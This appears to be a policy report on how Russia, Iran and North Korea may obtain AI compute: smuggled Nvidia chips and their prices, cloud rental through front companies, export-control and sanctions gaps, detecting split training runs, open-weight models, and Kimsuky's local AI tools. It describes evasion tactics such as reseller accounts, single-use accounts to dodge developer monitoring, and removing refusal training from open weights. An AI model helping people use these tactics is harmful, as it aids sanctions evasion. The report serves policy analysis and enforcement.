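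Five days after the hearing, prosecutors brought the two cases together. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive, so he may never stand trial on these claims.

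The new charges also complicate the count. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the intermediary in the Supermicro case as separate companies with separate suppliers. They may well be, but if some of the Supermicro servers were meant for Megaspeed, a few chips could have been counted twice.

### What barred buyers pay

Reported prices in China are consistent, at about $50,000 per chip. In 2024 a trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth $103 million, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. Epoch AI's list includes two brokers, known as William and Mike, whose deals come to about the same price per chip.

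| Reported deal | Chips | Total price | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong to mainland China, 2024 | about 2,000 | $103 million | about $51,000 |
| "William", China | 2,400 | $120 million | $50,000 |
| "Mike", China | 4,800 | $230 million | about $48,000 |
| Chinese universities, 2025–26 | 56 | $1.7 million | about $30,000 |
| India to Russia, 2024 | up to 8,888 | about $300 million | about $34,000 |
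| Iranian grey market | unknown | unknown | up to three times the world price |

Lawful buyers paid roughly $25,000 to $30,000 for an H100 in these years, so a Chinese buyer paid nearly double. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that resale prices are 1.5 to 2 times the original. The smuggler does not keep all of the difference, because many deals were for complete servers, whose price also covers processors, memory and networking equipment, and because intermediaries must also be paid.

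The Chinese universities seem to have paid less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that analyses trade and company records, found that universities and research institutes in China bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $30,000 each. However, the chips were part of much larger contracts, so a supplier could have put part of its margin on other items. Older or weaker models would also lower the average.

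Even a modest markup attracts smugglers. CNAS (2025) calculated that the likely profits from three reported cases were more than double what the Bureau of Industry and Security spends each year on enforcing export controls. The Bureau has since received more money, and the administration has requested 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which Gerut says would double the export-control workforce.

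### Russia's servers from India

Russia is the only one of the three states with a documented large delivery of data-centre GPUs. Bloomberg found in trade data that Shreya Life Sciences, a mid-sized Indian drug company, exported 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for about $300 million (TechSpot). The buyers were two Russian trading companies, Main Chain and I.S. The Bloomberg text in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How a Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (2024) describes the shipments as the latest in a series.

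Each server has room for eight GPUs, so 1,111 full servers would hold 8,888. Specifications exist for 998 of the servers and list H100s; the other 113 may have carried AMD's competing chip. Dividing $300 million by 8,888 gives about $34,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price.

Russia therefore paid about a third less than the Chinese buyers, most likely because the export was legal under Indian law. American and European rules restrict the sale of such servers to Russia, but an Indian exporter that accepts the risk of American penalties doesn't have to deceive its own customs service or pay a string of middlemen. So the price of a smuggled chip depends heavily on whether a country along the route allows the trade.

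If all the servers went to one site with fast links between them, they could pretrain a 70-billion-weight model in about three weeks and reach 10^26 FLOP in eleven months. But the importers were trading companies, and public records do not show who ended up with the servers. They could just as easily be scattered among banks, universities and defence contractors.

Nearly 9,000 GPUs in five months is equivalent to about 21,000 a year, almost as many as Russia's official supercomputing target for 2030 appears to require. At that rate, one willing exporter could have met the target in a year or so for around $720 million, which is less than Sber makes in a month.

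The trade did not last in that form. At the end of October 2024, within days of Bloomberg's report, the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya. The sanctions made it risky for banks and suppliers to deal with the company, but did not affect the servers already in Russia. There is little public evidence of what happened next. Another exporter may have taken over, or Dell and its distributors may have become more careful about who was buying eight-GPU servers in India.

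Russia's record with simpler chips suggests that replacement routes do appear. Gerut reports that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them American in origin. The comparison is loose, because microcontrollers cost a few dollars and go into many products, from cars to washing machines, whereas a single XE9680 server costs about $260,000 and has few buyers outside AI.

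### Iran and North Korea

There is no equivalent of the Shreya data for Iran or North Korea. The cases on Epoch AI's list and the large prosecutions all concern China. Neither Iran nor North Korea is publicly known to have a working cluster of data-centre GPUs.

**Iran.** The best evidence on Iran is the price of chips there, reportedly three times the world level, compared with less than twice in China. China has dozens of competing sellers and steady demand. A smuggler supplying Iran probably sells a few chips at a time, faces harsher penalties if caught and has fewer competitors.

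Iran has experienced buyers. Its purchasing networks have spent decades acquiring parts for aircraft, missiles and drones, and another of them came under sanctions in May 2026. Much of that trade ran through the United Arab Emirates, one of the transit points that Rybicki mentions. The 2026 war has disrupted the Gulf routes, which probably raises the cost of moving anything heavy. A full eight-GPU server weighs over 100 kilograms, so it can't be carried in a suitcase, but a lorry could bring it over the Turkish or Iraqi border. The disruption is therefore a greater problem for a cluster of 1,000 chips, which needs about 125 such servers, than for one or two machines.

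**North Korea.** Smugglers have already taken hundreds of thousands of export-controlled chips to China, so a North Korean buyer would not need to bring them from the United States. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips within China is not illegal. Taking them on to North Korea would violate United Nations sanctions, but the country has long experience of getting goods across its border with China.

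The state could easily afford it. The previous section's $240 million, a tenth of what TRM Labs thinks the Binance thieves still hold, would buy about 4,800 chips at Chinese black-market prices, which is the size of Mike's deal. That is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate for China, so a sale of that size would fall within the estimate's margin of error.

Smaller purchases would be even harder to notice. Sixteen GPUs, enough to run the largest open models, fit in two servers and would cost about $800,000.

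The lack of any confirmed case of chips reaching North Korea is weak evidence that none have arrived. C4ADS found the Chinese universities' chips in government procurement records, and it used trade data from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to trace another 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total. North Korea publishes no procurement records. Epoch AI's detection rate of 25 per cent comes from a trade with many sellers who advertise openly, and there is no good reason to apply it to a state that needs only one discreet supplier.

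However, a cluster of several thousand GPUs would be more conspicuous, and North Korea has few people who could run one. North Korea seems more likely to have a few modern servers than thousands.

### Seizure, fraud and repairs

Smuggled chips can be stopped before they reach the buyer, who may lose any money paid in advance. In a Florida case, prosecutors say that a fake property company helped to send 400 Nvidia A100s to China, but that law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. The Wire China describes a ring, broken up in December 2025, that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

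A barred buyer may also lose his money to the broker, since he cannot sue over chips that never arrive or arrive broken. If replica servers can get past inspectors, as prosecutors say happened in the Supermicro case, they could presumably fool an inexperienced customer too. Nobody has published a figure for these losses. If one shipment in five were lost to seizure or fraud, each $50,000 chip that arrived would effectively cost $62,500.

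Once the chips are running, the risk of losing them falls sharply. Investigations usually take years. Prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and the first charges came in March 2026. Even a successful prosecution does not recover servers from China, let alone from Russia or North Korea.

The remaining problem is maintenance, since Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s gives a sense of how much that matters. In 54 days, the company recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in their memory. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 9 per cent a year. The true loss is smaller, because a reset fixes many faults.

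Replacing 9 per cent of the chips in an Iranian cluster of 1,000 GPUs would take 90 chips a year and cost about $8 million if the price stayed at three times the world level. That is a serious expense for a programme with $115 million, but it would not stop the cluster from working. Independent repairers can reduce the cost. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips, with one repairing up to 500 a month. Russian and North Korean owners could probably send chips there more easily than Iranian owners could.

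With spare parts, a smuggled server can do useful work for four or five years, and nobody abroad can currently switch it off. Bills now before Congress that would require chips to report their location could change this for future models, but not for those already sold. Smuggling is slow and uncertain, but the servers are unusually dependable once they arrive. It therefore suits Russia's laboratories and Iran's planned national cluster far better than a hacker who needs computing power quickly.

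### Chinese-made chips

A state that can't get Nvidia's chips might buy Chinese ones, of which Huawei's Ascend series is the best known. The Ascend 910C, which reached customers in 2025, is rated at about four fifths of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and Huawei planned faster successors for 2026. A lawful buyer of these chips would get spare parts, software updates and technical support, none of which comes with a smuggled H100.

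In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world might breach US export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology to produce them. The threat is a much stronger deterrent to a Malaysian bank that needs dollars than to Sber or the Iranian government, which are already under sanctions.

Supply is the bigger obstacle. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Output has probably grown since, but the fact that Chinese companies have paid nearly double for smuggled Nvidia chips suggests that it still falls short of demand. Even Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing filings that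 Grunewald cites, though the company disputes the filings.

Legal imports have not made up the shortage. The United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland since. As long as Chinese laboratories are competing for chips, Beijing has a reason to keep Huawei's chips in China.

There is little evidence that Huawei's Ascend accelerators reach any of the three states in quantity. Russia is the most plausible customer, because its engineers could adapt their software to the chips. Huawei's past dealings suggest that it would not necessarily refuse Iran or North Korea. In 2019, American prosecutors charged the company with concealing business in Iran, a charge it denied, and The Washington Post reported that Huawei had secretly helped build North Korea's mobile phone network.

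A few thousand Ascend chips would be a small part of Huawei's production but would greatly expand what Iran or North Korea can do with AI. Whether either country gets them depends mainly on a political decision in Beijing, which American export controls can influence only indirectly.

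## Can a sanctioned state simply rent compute through intermediaries?

A state that rents chips does not have to smuggle, repair or power them. Chinese companies rent American chips abroad on a huge scale, mostly openly, because US export controls long covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. North Korea, Iran and Russia cannot rent chips this way under their own names because sanctions stop most reputable providers from serving them. There is no public evidence that any of the three has rented a large number of AI chips abroad, but a small rental through a front company would be cheap and hard to detect.

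### The gap in export controls

The main US export-control law lets the government regulate the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. A customer who logged in to a server in Malaysia moved no chip across a border, so the rules generally did not apply, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains.

The exemption had a limit. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in 2025 that giving customers access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in an arms-embargoed country.

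Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, distinguishes two gaps. The first concerns data centres in third countries, because the Bureau could always have attached conditions to the chips it licensed for export to them but did not. The second concerns data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American company there is not an export and so requires no licence to which the Bureau could attach conditions.

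The November 2026 rule addresses only the first gap and applies only above roughly 760 H100s, although *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described it as closing the loophole. CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* reported on 8 December that Senator Tom Cotton had written to the Treasury secretary about the second gap. Tan thinks Chinese companies use data centres in the United States less than those in other countries, because Washington can more easily collect intelligence in the United States.

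### What sanctions forbid

Sanctions restrict services as well as goods, so it makes no difference that a rented chip stays where it is.

**Iran.** US regulations bar anyone in the United States, and any American person or company elsewhere, from supplying goods, technology or services to Iran or its government, directly or indirectly. They also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. Selling to a middleman is illegal too if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the service is meant for Iran. A general licence issued in 2022 exempts communication services and the cloud hosting that supports them. This helps ordinary Iranians reach the internet, but the exemption does not cover supplying a GPU cluster to the government.

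**North Korea.** Executive Order 13722, from 2016, bans the direct or indirect supply of goods, services and technology in much the same terms, and freezes the property of the government and the ruling party. A 2017 United Nations resolution also bans selling the country computers and electrical equipment. That ban covers goods and does not mention renting computing power.

The American ban on services to Russia is narrower. Since September 2024 it has covered IT consultancy and design for anyone in Russia, as well as support and cloud services for business management software and for design and manufacturing software. It does not clearly cover renting out bare GPUs. But many of the most likely customers are sanctioned by name, including Sber, with which Americans may not deal at all. The European Union went further in October 2025, when it barred European companies from supplying AI and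 high-performance computing services to the Russian government and Russian firms.

These bans mostly depend on who the provider is. A Malaysian-owned company that rents American chips to an Iranian firm may not violate any American ban if no American person, bank or subsidiary takes part, although the US Treasury could still sanction the company for it. Export controls, by contrast, apply to an American chip wherever it goes.

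### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress would extend export controls to remote use, covering data centres both abroad and in the United States. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), in December 2025. The Senate had not voted by the end of July, according to Freshfields, and news reports since then mention no vote. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Freshfields thinks this one has a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence bill.

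The House version covers access over a network to any item under US jurisdiction, if the commerce secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate version names North Korea, China, Russia and Iran, plus Hong Kong and Macau, but covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS objects that a barred laboratory could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines, and wants the Senate version to cover such platforms too. The House version appears to cover software services as well, which could give the government power over access to closed models.

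If the bill passes, the Bureau would still have to write the restrictions. For the three states, the biggest change would be that foreign providers could then face American penalties for renting to them, even below the November rule's threshold. The bill would not solve the problem of providers not knowing who their customers are.

### How much China rents

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the total available to all customers, not only Chinese ones. King started with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that do not run clouds left 16 million, removing those used by American frontier laboratories left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million.

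The lower figure comes from reported cases of Chinese renting, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Analysts at ChinaTalk used a different method and estimated about 1 million. Providers don't publish the total, and the US government doesn't seem to have it either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was still mapping how Chinese firms rent chips overseas.

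If the estimate of 670,000 H100-equivalents is right, China rents about as much compute as Epoch AI thinks it has smuggled. IAPS cites a 60 per cent increase in China's compute from renting, which implies that the country has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own. Epoch AI estimates that it has nearer 2 million, which would make the increase only about a third.

Individual deals are easier to check. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that is a little more than twice as fast as an H100. These chips equal about 34,000 H100s and could deliver 10^26 FLOP in three months. A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan says these were enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That seems too strong, since they equal about 5,000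 H100s, which could pretrain a 70-billion-weight model in five weeks and reach 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half.

Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia is already reserved for Chinese customers under five- to seven-year contracts. A hidden customer would struggle to get such a contract, because a provider will want to know whether a client can pay before building a data centre for that client alone.

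### Prices

Published rental rates for an H100 in 2025 ranged from about $2 an hour at small specialist providers to about $4 at the large American clouds. Prices have changed considerably since, but $3 is a reasonable middle figure for rough estimates. At that rate, renting sixteen H100s costs about $420,000 a year. Buying sixteen on the Chinese black market would cost about $800,000, so renting is cheaper for anyone who needs them for less than two years, even before counting the buyer's electricity and repairs. At Iranian grey-market prices, renting could stay cheaper for more than three years.

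Large customers pay less. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per chip. If the contract runs for three to five years, that is between $0.80 and $1.35 an hour for each H100-equivalent.

Rental prices inside China have also been low at times. According to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a building boom left some data centres using as little as a fifth of their capacity, and the monthly rent for an H100 server fell from 180,000 to 75,000 yuan. For a server with eight GPUs, that is a drop from about $4.30 to $1.80 per GPU-hour. The glut may well have passed, since Chinese laboratories are again competing for chips.

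A barred customer also has to pay the intermediary, and nobody has published a figure for that markup. If it were the same as for smuggled chips in China, an H100-hour would cost $4.50 to $6, and buying smuggled chips would become cheaper than renting after about a year of constant use. But many users, such as a team that fine-tunes a model twice a year, would leave a smuggled server idle most of the time.

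### North Korea, Iran and Russia as tenants

In the best-known warning, a 2024 survey of North Korean AI research, Hyuk Kim argued that North Korea could use front companies to rent from commercial clouds, and urged governments to talk to providers about the risk. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Kim did not accuse any provider. Kim's evidence concerned what North Koreans were working on, such as a wargame that used reinforcement learning and a 2022 study by nuclear scientists of algorithms for reactors. One paper had a co-author linked to China Unicom, a state-owned Chinese telecoms company under US financial restrictions. This evidence suggests that North Korean researchers would like more compute and have contacts who could help them get it, but it does not show that anyone rented it.

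There is better evidence that North Korean hackers have rented computing power to launder money. The security firm Mandiant judged in 2023 that the group APT43 probably used stolen cryptocurrency to pay for mining services, which produce new coins with no visible link to the theft. Mining machines are often specialised devices that cannot run an AI model. Still, if Mandiant was right, North Korean hackers had found companies that would rent them computing power in exchange for cryptocurrency without learning who they were, and the same approach could work with a careless GPU provider.

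No public case shows Iran renting AI chips, and the closest parallel involves ordinary servers. In 2023 the security firm Halcyon reported that Cloudzy, a hosting company registered in the United States, was almost certainly run from Tehran. Cloudzy rented servers from larger providers and resold them to customers who needed to give little more than an email address. Halcyon linked Cloudzy's servers to hacking groups from several countries, including Iran, North Korea and Russia. Cloudzy's chief executive disputed the findings and said only a small share of its customers were malicious. If Halcyon was right, the larger providers were unknowingly supplying a company run from Tehran.

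**Russia.** Russian companies can rent GPUs at home from Yandex and from Sber's cloud business. This helps a ministry or start-up with no chips of its own, but doesn't add to the country's total supply. Russia also lost capacity abroad in 2024, when Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business and kept a large data centre in Finland. Russia could plausibly be renting GPUs on a large scale in Kazakhstan, the Gulf or China, but no documented case compares with the servers that arrived from India.

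Chinese cloud providers are probably the most promising source for all three. China has many of them, some of which rent out smuggled Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company that leases chips to a Russian one breaks no Chinese law. Large providers such as Alibaba and Tencent do business worldwide and have much to lose from American sanctions, but a small provider with a few hundred GPUs and only Chinese customers has less to fear. North Korea is a harder case because China is bound by United Nations sanctions, but North Korean IT workers in China already have local helpers who could rent a few machines in their own names.

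### Paid access to closed models

A state can also pay to use a hosted model instead of renting servers to run one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their AI services in North Korea, Iran or Russia, so users there need a false account or a reseller. Use of these services is the best-documented form of remote access by the three states. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts linked to hacking groups from all three states and China. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean IT workers were using Claude to get remote programming jobs and then do the work. The companies generally did not disclose which of these users paid.

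Resellers buy access to AI models in bulk and sell it on. Russian websites openly offer foreign models for roubles. Some resellers are very large. Anthropic said in February 2026 that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, partly to serve Chinese laboratories that were copying Anthropic's models. A developer would struggle to pick out a sanctioned user among such a network's ordinary customers, because it sees only the reseller's accounts.

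Subscriptions to closed models are also affordable. Accounts for 1,500 IT workers at $200 a month each would cost $3.6 million a year. Renting 240 H100s, which might be enough to serve the same workers with an open model, would cost about $6.3 million a year, and the closed model would probably be better.

The drawback is that the developer can read what users ask. That matters little to an IT worker fixing a website, but a weapons designer would be giving an American company a record of the work. Developers also refuse some requests and search their logs for signs of hacking. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware author who used each account for a single conversation and then abandoned it. OpenAI still found and banned the accounts, and it published a description of the malware.

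### What can expose a hidden customer

No general American rule requires cloud companies to establish who is really behind a customer. They collect names, addresses, card details and internet addresses, mainly to get paid and prevent fraud. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. It would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain transactions, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. In July 2026, Michelle Nie of CNAS was still calling for one, in an article quoted by Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. A weaker proposal from June would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

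Nie gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The university had made little effort to hide. Better checks would catch careless customers, but Tan notes that shell companies can conceal a firm's owners and private networks can disguise a user's location.

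A bank transfer from a newly formed company with no website or staff looks suspicious, especially if the company orders many GPUs. Cryptocurrency avoids the bank, but firms such as TRM Labs trace stolen coins for years, and a provider that accepts them could have them frozen or seized. Payment trails are therefore a serious risk for North Korea in particular, but a fine-tuning job that takes an afternoon could finish months before investigators trace the payment.

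Providers generally say that they do not inspect what customers run, but they record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data the chips exchange. Heim and colleagues argue that these records are enough to estimate a job's size and distinguish large-scale training from inference. The records do not show who the customer is, so sixteen GPUs answering questions in Korean could belong to a small company in Seoul rather than to North Korea.

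American intelligence agencies may see more because, as Tan notes, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows them to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. A state that rents from one of these providers could therefore reveal its work as well as its identity. Once the agencies had identified the customer, they might prefer watching it to having its account closed.

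### Sudden closure

A provider can close an account within minutes. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. The refiner went to court and soon got its services back, but a front company for North Korea could hardly take a provider to court.

The customer can also lose access because of someone else's problems. A data-centre company owned by Bain Capital removed Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm suspected of smuggling, as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Anyone renting chips from Megaspeed at that site would have had to find others. The developer of a closed model can also cut off all its users at once. IAPS notes that Anthropic shut off access to two of its models after the Commerce Department's letter about foreign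 users.

The effect of an account closure depends on the job. A team that has fine-tuned a model and downloaded the new weights loses only its deposit. A team running a model for staff can move to another provider, perhaps within days if it keeps a second account ready. A closure disrupts pretraining far more. Engineers save their progress regularly, so they would lose only hours of work, but they would then need to find another 2,000 linked GPUs under a new name.

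### Training runs split among providers

A large customer might try to look like several small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. They consider three versions: running the parts of a job one after another, running them side by side at different providers, and disguising training as something else.

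Their proposed detection method sets limits on three measurements of each job: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds any of them counts as possible training. For total operations they suggest a limit of about 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 that would bring a whole training run under regulation. The method then adds up a customer's suspicious jobs over time, including jobs that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. If the total or the overall speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

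Disguising a training run does not help much against this, because adding fake activity cannot reduce the computation the run needs. Splitting the run into consecutive parts does not help either, since the speed limit applies to the parts together. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so low that a frontier run would take three or four years to finish unnoticed, and the model would be out of date by then. For a 10^26 FLOP run, that limit is equivalent to roughly 2,000 to 2,700 H100s in constant use.

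They acknowledge that detection fails when training is split into parts that barely communicate. The experiments they cite cut communication by a factor of 500, but only for models of up to a billion weights on four servers. However, a July 2026 report from the research organisation RAND found that training across distant data centres had matured rapidly since 2023.

The method Seferis and Fist propose is weaker at identifying customers. It adds up jobs by customer, so it relies on providers knowing which accounts belong together and reporting large jobs to one another or to a regulator. They have not tested it on real cloud records. They assume that fewer than ten providers in the world can host frontier training and that these could be persuaded to cooperate. American companies may cooperate, but a Chinese provider would have little reason to send its records to a regulator that Washington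 trusts.

Among the three states, only Russia is likely to attempt a run large enough for this method to catch. Iran could rent about 4,400 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each with its entire earmarked budget, but its planned national centre is much smaller. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes less than a twenty-thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP limit, so a provider could stop that job only if it knew who the customer was.

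## How far do freely downloadable models meet the need?

No provider can check who is using a downloaded model or cut off their access. The best open models are also nearly as good as the best closed ones. In December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed one on a general test, and open models have recently been four to seven months behind on hacking. But users must supply their own compute. A small model runs on a gaming graphics card, while the strongest open model needs about 24 H100s, and a service for a large ministry needs hundreds.

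### What a download provides

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes the advantages of open models. Users can run an open model privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to their own tasks. The developer cannot change or withdraw it. These properties are useful to both hospitals and weapons laboratories.

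Open weights also remove most of the developer's means of preventing misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users and improve the safeguards when somebody gets around them. Once the weights are public, the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which whoever holds the weights can often undo. Refusals hardly hindered AISI when it tested recent open models on hacking.

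The law is also little obstacle. US export controls do not cover openly published weights. The licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese model published in July 2026, sets conditions for large commercial users. TechInformed reports that these conditions don't apply to internal use, so a ministry that ran the model only for its own staff would not have to meet them.

Anyone can copy Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights and run them on machines with no outside connection, as Forkast points out. The download takes about 31 hours at 100 megabits a second, so a North Korean IT worker in China could download the weights over a weekend and send them to North Korea on a drive.

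Many people use open models through a company that hosts them rather than downloading them. That company can see the requests and cut off the user, so a state that uses a hosted model has the same problems as any other customer hiding its identity. The malware that Ukraine linked to Russian military intelligence in 2025 depended on a hosted copy of the Chinese model Qwen.

### The gap between open and closed models

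*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in days. It used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, because the index puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

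The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Other flagship open models were between 71 and 175 days behind when their weights came out. A state that always downloads the newest open model can therefore expect to be two to six months behind at each release, and further behind just before the next one.

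Other general measures give similar results. On its own index, Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a difference in score about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap can also widen quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a separate Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that only one closed model, at 58, was ahead of it on launch day. Six weeks later the best closed models led by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

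These figures may make open models look better than they are. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found, across 17 tests, that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not. Closed laboratories also have unreleased models, and open models are further behind those than behind the ones on sale.

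The gap is wider in hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. In July 2026 it found that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reached a similar figure in October for GLM-5.2's successor.

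A few months can make a large difference in hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with AISI's result, because in April 2026, just before GLM-5.2 came out, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it less useful to hackers. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

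The removal therefore lowered the score by about a tenth, while the rest of the new training had more than doubled it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, including long programming jobs. Breaking software requires many of the skills needed to write and debug it, so a developer probably cannot remove one ability without damaging the other. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further on the material the developer left out.

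Government tests show the same rise. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Less than five months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new Kimi model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi's weights were published in November, so it lagged the Anthropic model by about five months.

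### What Genians found on Kimsuky's servers

The best evidence that a sanctioned state runs models on its own machines comes from Genians, a South Korean security firm. It published its findings in August 2026 after months of studying logs from servers used by Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. Kimsuky used the servers to control infected computers, test malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI.

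Genians found traces of the programs Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Ollama had left key files that it creates on first launch, so the group had run the program as well as downloading it. GPT4All had left a database from a feature that lets a model search the user's documents before it answers. For Msty, the logs contained an installation file and the component that runs models locally.

Ollama, GPT4All and Msty are programs that run models, not models themselves. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) describes them correctly, but The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* mistakenly calls them "open models". The mistake matters because the same program can run a weak model on a laptop or a strong one on a server. Genians does not name any model that Kimsuky ran, or the hardware. The group had collected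 software for running models on Nvidia GPUs, but that software also works with cheap gaming cards.

The document database is the clearest sign of what the group wanted. A spy agency that steals thousands of files has to find the few that matter, and a local model can help find them without sending any files to a foreign company. Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities*, which covers the firm's announcement, says that the group used its local system to analyse stolen documents. The technical report supports the weaker claim that Kimsuky tried to connect documents it held to a model, and could use such a system on stolen ones.

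Genians also found speech-recognition software, which could turn recorded calls into searchable text, and components for building AI agents into the group's own programs. It found these alongside saved pages from Korean blogs, many of them introductory tutorials. One explained how to extract text from audio files.

Genians found no evidence in the logs that Kimsuky had trained or fine-tuned a model of its own. It found neither large training datasets nor the files that fine-tuning produces. It concluded that the group was still learning how to fit existing AI into its attacks.

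Kimsuky still used foreign services alongside its local models. The logs show a user writing a question in Korean, putting it through Google Translate and pasting the English into ChatGPT. The group also used Cursor, a commercial programming assistant. Its local models may not have been good enough for this work, or the hackers may have seen little need to hide it.

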